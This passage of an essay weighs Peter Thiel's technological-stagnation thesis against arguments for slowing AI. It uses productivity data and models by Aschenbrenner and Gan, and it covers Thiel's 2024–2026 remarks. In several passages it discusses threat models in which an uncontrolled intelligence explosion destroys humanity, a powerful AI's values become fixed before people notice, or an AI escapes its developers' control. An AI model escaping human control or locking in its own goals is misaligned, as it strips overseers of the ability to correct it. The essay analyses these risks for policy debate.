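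But Bivens and Mishel also found that productivity, or output per hour, had risen by 72 per cent over the same period. Most of the gain went to higher earners and owners of capital. (Some of the gap between productivity and pay is an artefact, because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produce.) Flat wages are therefore poor evidence that technology has stalled. More recently, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that productivity rose by 2.2 per cent in the year to mid-2026, while real hourly compensation fell by 0.1 per cent. Workers' share of output was 52.9 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

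The same reader disputed Thiel's claim that Americans work many more hours than they used to, citing a 5 per cent fall in average annual hours, from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. Thiel may have been thinking of households. Many more women had paid jobs by 2008, so a typical couple could be working longer even though the average worker was not. Either way, working hours are a better measure of how people live than of technology.

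Total factor productivity is a better test. Its growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, and economists usually treat it as a proxy for technological progress. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output rose by 2.6 per cent and combined inputs by 1.7 per cent, so productivity grew by 0.8 per cent (the figures are rounded). Long-run American figures show productivity growth of about 2 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 and about half a per cent between 1973 and 1995. Growth recovered to nearly 1.5 per cent for about a decade, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then fell again.

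This is the best evidence for the stagnation thesis. Critics usually reply that statisticians undercount free services and better products. Statisticians surely do, but they also undercounted antibiotics and refrigerators, so bad measurement could explain the slowdown only if it had become much worse since 1973.

### Are good ideas running out?

Tyler Cowen presented an economist's version of the thesis at the 2011 Summit, in a talk that shared its title with his book from earlier that year. Cowen argued that Americans grew rich by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children with little schooling, and great inventions such as electricity, cars and indoor plumbing. By the 1970s they had picked most of it. He thought the internet gave people a lot of enjoyment but few jobs and little revenue. Cowen dedicated the book to Thiel and the economist Michael Mandel, so his agreement with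 Thiel is hardly independent confirmation.

They explain the slowdown differently. Thiel told The Harvard Salient that running out of easy discoveries is the "nature" explanation and that he leans towards "nurture", meaning that scientists became risk-averse and bureaucratic and regulators hindered progress. The difference matters because culture and regulation can change, whereas easy discoveries can't be made a second time.

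In the same interview Thiel pointed out that around 100 times as many PhDs are being produced as in the 1920s. Even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, he said, the average scientist must be 99 per cent less productive. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this more carefully in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth that research produces by the effective number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. They found that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

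Computer chips are their most useful case. Moore's law held for decades, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Kurzweil's curve stayed smooth because companies kept adding researchers. That fits his second feedback loop, in which success attracts more resources, but no country can multiply its researchers by 18 every few decades indefinitely. AI might make that kind of growth possible if it can do the research itself.

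The result also counts against Thiel's "nurture" explanation. Chipmakers had plenty of money, talent and ambition, and they never needed approval from anything like the Food and Drug Administration, yet their research productivity still fell. Regulation may well have slowed progress further in medicine and nuclear power, but ideas seem to get harder to find even where regulation isn't an obstacle.

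### The popcorn objection

Thiel's jibe about sitting back with popcorn is a separate complaint about Kurzweil, that if progress accelerates by itself, nobody in particular has to invent anything. Kurzweil sometimes gave him grounds for this. He opened his 2009 talk on his critics by saying that if everything was "going to hell in a handbasket", exponentially growing technologies would save us.

Thiel is criticizing an attitude here, which doesn't show that the curves are inaccurate, since even a true forecast could make people lazy. His objection would affect the data only if belief in the curves slowed progress, and the history of chips suggests the opposite. Kurzweil's own essay mentions a rival explanation of Moore's law from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers worked harder because they expected a doubling,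 planned for it, and feared that competitors would get there first.

Thiel is still right that progress takes effort, and the 18-fold rise in chip researchers is good evidence of this. He can make that point without rejecting Kurzweil's curves.

### AI and the figures for 2026

In June 2025 Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet had in the late 1990s. He thought the internet might have added one percentage point to annual growth for 10 or 15 years, and he wasn't sure AI would be enough to end the stagnation. An extra point for 15 years would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but far short of a Singularity. He also thought it unhealthy that AI was the only thing advancing, and said he would like to see trips to Mars and cures for dementia as well.

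This forecast of what AI can do already looks too low. In November 2026 AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A month earlier, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, work of a kind that had taken experts years. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at first, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

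Thiel's forecast was about the economy, however, and there he has a better case. He told The Harvard Salient that people may judge progress by any measurable standard, such as plane speeds, cancer cures or income per person. He suspects that anyone who prefers something vague like happiness secretly agrees that measurable progress is lacking. This is a debating trick, since it treats every objection as an admission, and some real improvements are hard to measure. But freelance projects and output per hour both meet his standard, and they currently support very different conclusions about progress.

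American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Quarterly figures jump around, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a take-off. Over the full year the rise was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The table compares growth rates for longer periods, which the bureau published in August, before it revised its historical data.

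| Output per hour, yearly growth | All business except farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Long-run average | 2.1% (since 1947) | 2.1% (since 1987) |

Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a bad decade to its long-run average. AI can't explain all of the recovery, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT's release. Growth in total factor productivity looks weaker still. The yearly figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, average only 0.7 per cent from 2022 to 2025, and growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, when AI was improving fastest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that total factor productivity fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023.

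None of this rules out a later surge. Companies took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors, and most of the AI results above are only weeks or months old. At least one of Nordhaus's warning signs has also strengthened, since workers' share of output is at a record low and everyone else's is therefore at a record high. But workers' share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or less competition between firms.

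So far AI has affected the physical economy mainly through companies' spending on it. Rainey reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment up by 37.4 per cent. Investment in housing fell by 3.3 per cent because data centres were displacing home building.

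## Is it worse for AI to come too late or too soon?

People who agree on how fast AI is advancing can still disagree about whether it should advance faster. The Singularity Institute wanted the safety problem solved before powerful AI arrived. On this view, extra years are valuable because researchers can use them to work out how to build it safely. Thiel thought a stagnant economy might collapse during those years.

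### The case for safety first

In her 2009 Summit talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that intelligence can transform the world, because a smarter agent finds more ways to get what it wants, and that an intelligence explosion may be sudden. She said an uncontrolled explosion would kill everybody and destroy almost everything people care about, while a controlled one could save humanity. She also said that none of these claims relied on Moore's law or accelerating change, so Thiel's evidence about wages and energy does not count against them.

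Salamon expected an intelligence explosion to be sudden because software is easy to copy and edit. The first digital mind would be hard to make, but it could then simply be copied. Engineers could also test changes to it in minutes, whereas raising and educating a person takes about 20 years. She allowed that the first one might cost a million dollars a day to run, in which case there would be few copies at first. Her argument shows that an explosion could be fast, which is enough to make preparation worthwhile.

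Her third claim needs more support. Some people hoped that AIs would keep humans as trading partners, and Salamon answered that an AI could surely build better partners out of the same atoms. That follows if the AI's goals are largely arbitrary. But engineers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds. The AIs they build might have goals much closer to human ones, or might only seem to.

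She drew some hope from the fact that engineers can choose what to build. A bridge builder has to understand only the bridge being built, and an AI designer likewise needs only one mind that behaves predictably. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a summary posted that same day, Wood (2009) reports that she also said a well-engineered AI could keep its goals permanently. A mistake in those goals could therefore be permanent too. She and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, made the same case in a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*.

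### Would slower growth help?

In 2013 Yudkowsky concluded from the safety-first view that the stagnation might be good news, almost the reverse of Thiel's conclusion. He had grown up thinking that economic growth accounted for most of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he still thought growth was good if the future held only steady progress. But he expected a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and he thought growth helped unfriendly AI.

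He gave two reasons. Safety research needs a long series of insights, each building on the last, while many teams working at once can build an unsafe AI from separate pieces. Unsafe AI also gains more from computing power than safety research does. A richer world has more researchers and more computers, but neither does much to speed up work that must be done in sequence.

If powerful AI is 40 years away and the safety work will take 30, the work will be finished ten years early. If the economy moves twice as fast, AI might arrive in 20 years while the safety work still takes 25, because so many of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. AI would then arrive five years too soon. These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If faster growth cut the safety work to 18 years, it would still be finished before AI arrived.

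Yudkowsky asked only whether a conscientious person should take opportunities to speed up economic growth, and wasn't proposing to sabotage the economy. He thought any one person's effect on growth was tiny. Still, he had held back from writing up his own ideas for raising growth, such as a city served entirely by robotic electric cars.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, replied that he had the effect of growth backwards. If output rises while the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. Self-driving cars, for example, give researchers back the hours they spend in traffic. This is true, but the gain may be small. A researcher who thinks for eight hours a day and gains a ninth would finish 30 years of work in about 27. To save much more time, growth would have to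 speed up thinking itself. The people building unsafe AI would also gain the extra hour.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, objected that Yudkowsky's argument required a long list of claims to all be true. He put the chance of that below 1 per cent, and added that even then, the harm from growth would be quite small. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look impossible by listing enough steps and ignoring the other routes to it, as one could have done with the moon landing. His warning about long lists is fair, but it doesn't address Christiano's point that the harm would be small.

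Thiel's own thesis gives another reason to doubt that stagnation delays AI. As someone in the same discussion noted, Thiel regarded computing as the exception to the stagnation. AI did improve enormously during years of weak productivity growth. Other participants worried that a poorer society would be more bitter and less willing to cooperate, or would take technological risks to restore growth. Their argument about AI safety resembles Thiel's fear of zero-sum politics.

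### Growing rich enough to be careful

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) makes the best-developed argument that stagnation is dangerous, and it does not rely on debt or populism. It models an economy that produces ordinary goods, which create some risk of ending civilisation, and safety goods, which reduce that risk. The risk at any moment is proportional to *C*^ε / *H*^β, where *C* is total consumption and *H* is total safety spending. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption increases the risk, and β measures how strongly safety spending reduces it.

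Suppose ε is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Doubling both consumption and safety multiplies the risk by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 per cent. If society always spent the same share on safety, the risk would rise for ever. But people who already consume a lot gain less from consuming more, while staying alive to enjoy it becomes more valuable to them. They therefore move workers and scientists into safety as they get richer, even if they are selfish and impatient. Risk climbs, peaks and then falls. (If β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even at a fixed share. If ε is far larger, catastrophe may be unavoidable.)

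Aschenbrenner calls the middle stretch a "time of perils", when people can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth gets them through it sooner. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one over a century is 39 per cent. If society passes through the same stages in 50 years, the chance is 22 per cent. If growth stopped halfway, society would remain exposed to the risk indefinitely.

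Aschenbrenner and Trammell's later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), kept both reasons for speed, that it shortens exposure to risk and that it increases willingness to pay for safety. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they criticise earlier work for assuming that "stagnation is perfectly safe". They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high.

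The timescale makes this hard to apply to AI. Aschenbrenner shared a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One reader noticed that the graphs spanned hundreds of years, and that in one of them faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. If AI arrives within that century, the later benefits may never come. Another reader replied that different growth rates could compress the curve into decades. That is mathematically true, but it doesn't show that people would become careful that quickly.

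Another participant in the discussion compared the model to deciding whether to walk or run in the rain. Running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, you would hit the same number at any speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. "State risk" builds up every month that a dangerous system exists, and "step risk" comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the gain arrives.

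Aschenbrenner's reasoning suits existing nuclear arsenals, because the risk from them builds up the longer they exist. The institute was mainly worried about the act of building the first AI able to improve itself, where the risk comes more from taking the step than from how long it takes. Hurrying through that step doesn't make it safer, but preparing for it might.

The model also assumes that society chooses its safety spending sensibly. A comment under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays researcher Carl Shulman's objection that countries, however rich, may spend on dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. People may also not be the ones choosing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone realises how much danger growth creates, so the later shift towards safety might not happen.

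### What a delay costs

Delaying AI and rushing it can both be dangerous, so the answer depends on how large each danger is. Suppose that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, has a 0.3 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and that safe AI would remove that danger. If we wait 20 years for AI, the chance that civilisation survives this danger in the meantime is 0.997^20, or 94.2 per cent, so the delay lowers the probability of survival by about 6 percentage points.

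If building AI now has a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers that chance below about 26 per cent. The required drop is less than 6 points because some of the futures lost while waiting would have been lost to AI anyway.

A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent is high, since it adds up to 26 per cent over a century. One of Aschenbrenner's readers took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, removed the risks that would probably vanish if growth stopped, and got 0.3 to 4 per cent per century. Even at 4 per cent, a 20-year delay adds less than one percentage point of risk. On those figures, the institute is right if two decades of safety work do almost any good.

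Thiel could reply that stagnation itself makes war and tyranny more likely. If it raised the yearly risk to 1 per cent, a 20-year delay would carry a risk of about 18 per cent, and AI risk would have to fall from 30 to about 14 per cent to offset it. His argument therefore depends heavily on how much more dangerous a stagnant world is, which he has never quantified. He could also point out that a calculation about the survival of civilisation leaves out the roughly 60 million people who die every year, many of whom faster medical progress might save.

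### Speeding up some things and slowing others

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The argument so far has instead treated technology as one thing that moves faster or slower. Someone who follows Bostrom's approach can want better cancer drugs as soon as possible and superhuman AI much later. Most of the progress Thiel found lacking in 2009, especially in medicine and transport, is compatible with caution about AI.

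Energy is a harder case, because cheap electricity also powers the data centres that train AI. Wealth also speeds up AI, as Yudkowsky feared. But a new antibiotic does very little to speed it up, so it would make no sense to ban antibiotics to slow AI down.

Gan's model of an AI company also shows that more safety need not always mean waiting. The company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Moving some from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in a pessimistic scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in a milder one, without delaying any new capability. The starting figures are assumptions, so the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

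Thiel's history of nuclear power suggests how the approach might go wrong. In an August 2024 interview with Joe Rogan, partly transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he argued that the real turning point for nuclear power was India's first bomb test in 1974, and that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were only the official explanation. The test showed how easily a country could turn civilian technology into weapons. Letting only some countries have reactors looked unfair, and policing all of them seemed to require a world government. In Thiel's account, regulators therefore made new plants too expensive to build, and a useful technology stalled along with the dangerous one.

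He was slightly wrong about India, whose reactor came from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. Slower growth in electricity demand also hurt nuclear power in the 1970s. Governments can sometimes separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, too. As a reader of the transcript pointed out, a country can run power stations on imported fuel without the enrichment plants that could make material for bombs.

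Large AI training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need so many chips. Gan warns that it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. A limit on the largest training runs therefore looks more practical than rules about what each researcher may study, and it would leave most medical uses of AI alone.

### What Thiel conceded in 2024

Thiel also told Rogan that stagnation may have been "partially protective". If hypersonic weapons and small nuclear reactors had kept advancing at the old pace, he said, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here and the whole world would be blown up". He still thought stagnation had badly damaged society, but this was a large concession, since in 2009 he had named delay as the danger that worried him most. If stagnation held back weapons as well as medicines, it may have lowered the yearly risk of catastrophe, which would weaken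 the case for hurrying.

He also conceded that effective altruists and Luddites, whom he said he disliked, were "winning the arguments" about AI, and he expected governments to regulate or outlaw it. In his view, computers had escaped heavy regulation because what happened on the internet mostly stayed there, but AI would not stay there. He added that if Silicon Valley's most positive story ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too.

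Rogan insisted that America could not slow down because China would race ahead. Thiel had made much the same argument about unscrupulous developers in 2007, but now he offered a reason to doubt it. He said the Chinese Communist Party was fanatical about control and had already pushed aside the heads of its big internet companies, so it might restrain an AI that could escape its control. He said he didn't fully believe this. He was much firmer in opposing global control of AI computing, which he thought sounded even worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

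### The Antichrist lectures

That fear of global control became the main theme of Thiel's Antichrist lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. He warned that "the Antichrist will come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop", according to recordings described in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He said people frightened of extinction would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety". He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they wanted such a government to stop science.

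Thiel developed the idea in a 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe in the religious magazine *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the legionnaires are naive and don't know whom they serve, and that by campaigning for treaties and moratoriums they build the institutions a future tyrant would need.

The political part of this argument doesn't depend on the theology, and it should be included in the calculation about delay. Aschenbrenner's model explicitly leaves out the risk of a permanent, worldwide authoritarian state. If the treaty needed for a 20-year delay carried a 3 per cent chance of producing one, the delay would be justified only if it cut AI risk from 30 per cent to about 23 per cent, instead of 26. This weakens the case for delay but doesn't defeat it, and Thiel gives no reason to think the chance of tyranny is much higher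 than 3 per cent.

Thiel also describes his opponents inaccurately. Bostrom proposed speeding up some technologies, and Yudkowsky wanted robotic cars and mocked people who protested against nuclear power. Yudkowsky did once hope for slower growth in general, so Thiel has some basis for calling him a friend of stagnation. But Yudkowsky now wants to stop "the race for superintelligence by international treaty", according to his article in The Atlantic, quoted by Gizmodo. Countries have had a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970 without forming a world government, although enforcing a ban on superintelligence would probably require closer monitoring of private companies.

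Yudkowsky answered the religious charge drily in a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), saying he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. That is a reason for suspicion, but Thiel's argument could be convenient for him and still be correct. Lichtenberg makes a better objection that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

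Thiel became harsher during 2026. Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that, at the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, Thiel called Pope Leo XIV an unwitting "Chinese communist agent" for asking for rules on AI. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion two years earlier that China might itself restrain AI. In Nashville that autumn, he said effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", according to recordings described by Tuddenham (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*.

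Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of new AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. All three run companies that compete to build AI, so Thiel can't easily dismiss them as Luddites. However, established companies can also benefit from rules that hold back newcomers.

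If powerful AI is only a few years away, the relevant delay is probably much shorter than 20 years. At a 0.3 per cent yearly risk from other causes, waiting two years would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points, so a pause that reduced the risk from AI by one point would be worth it. This assumes the AI systems already in use are fairly safe, because otherwise Gan's state risk would keep building up during the pause.
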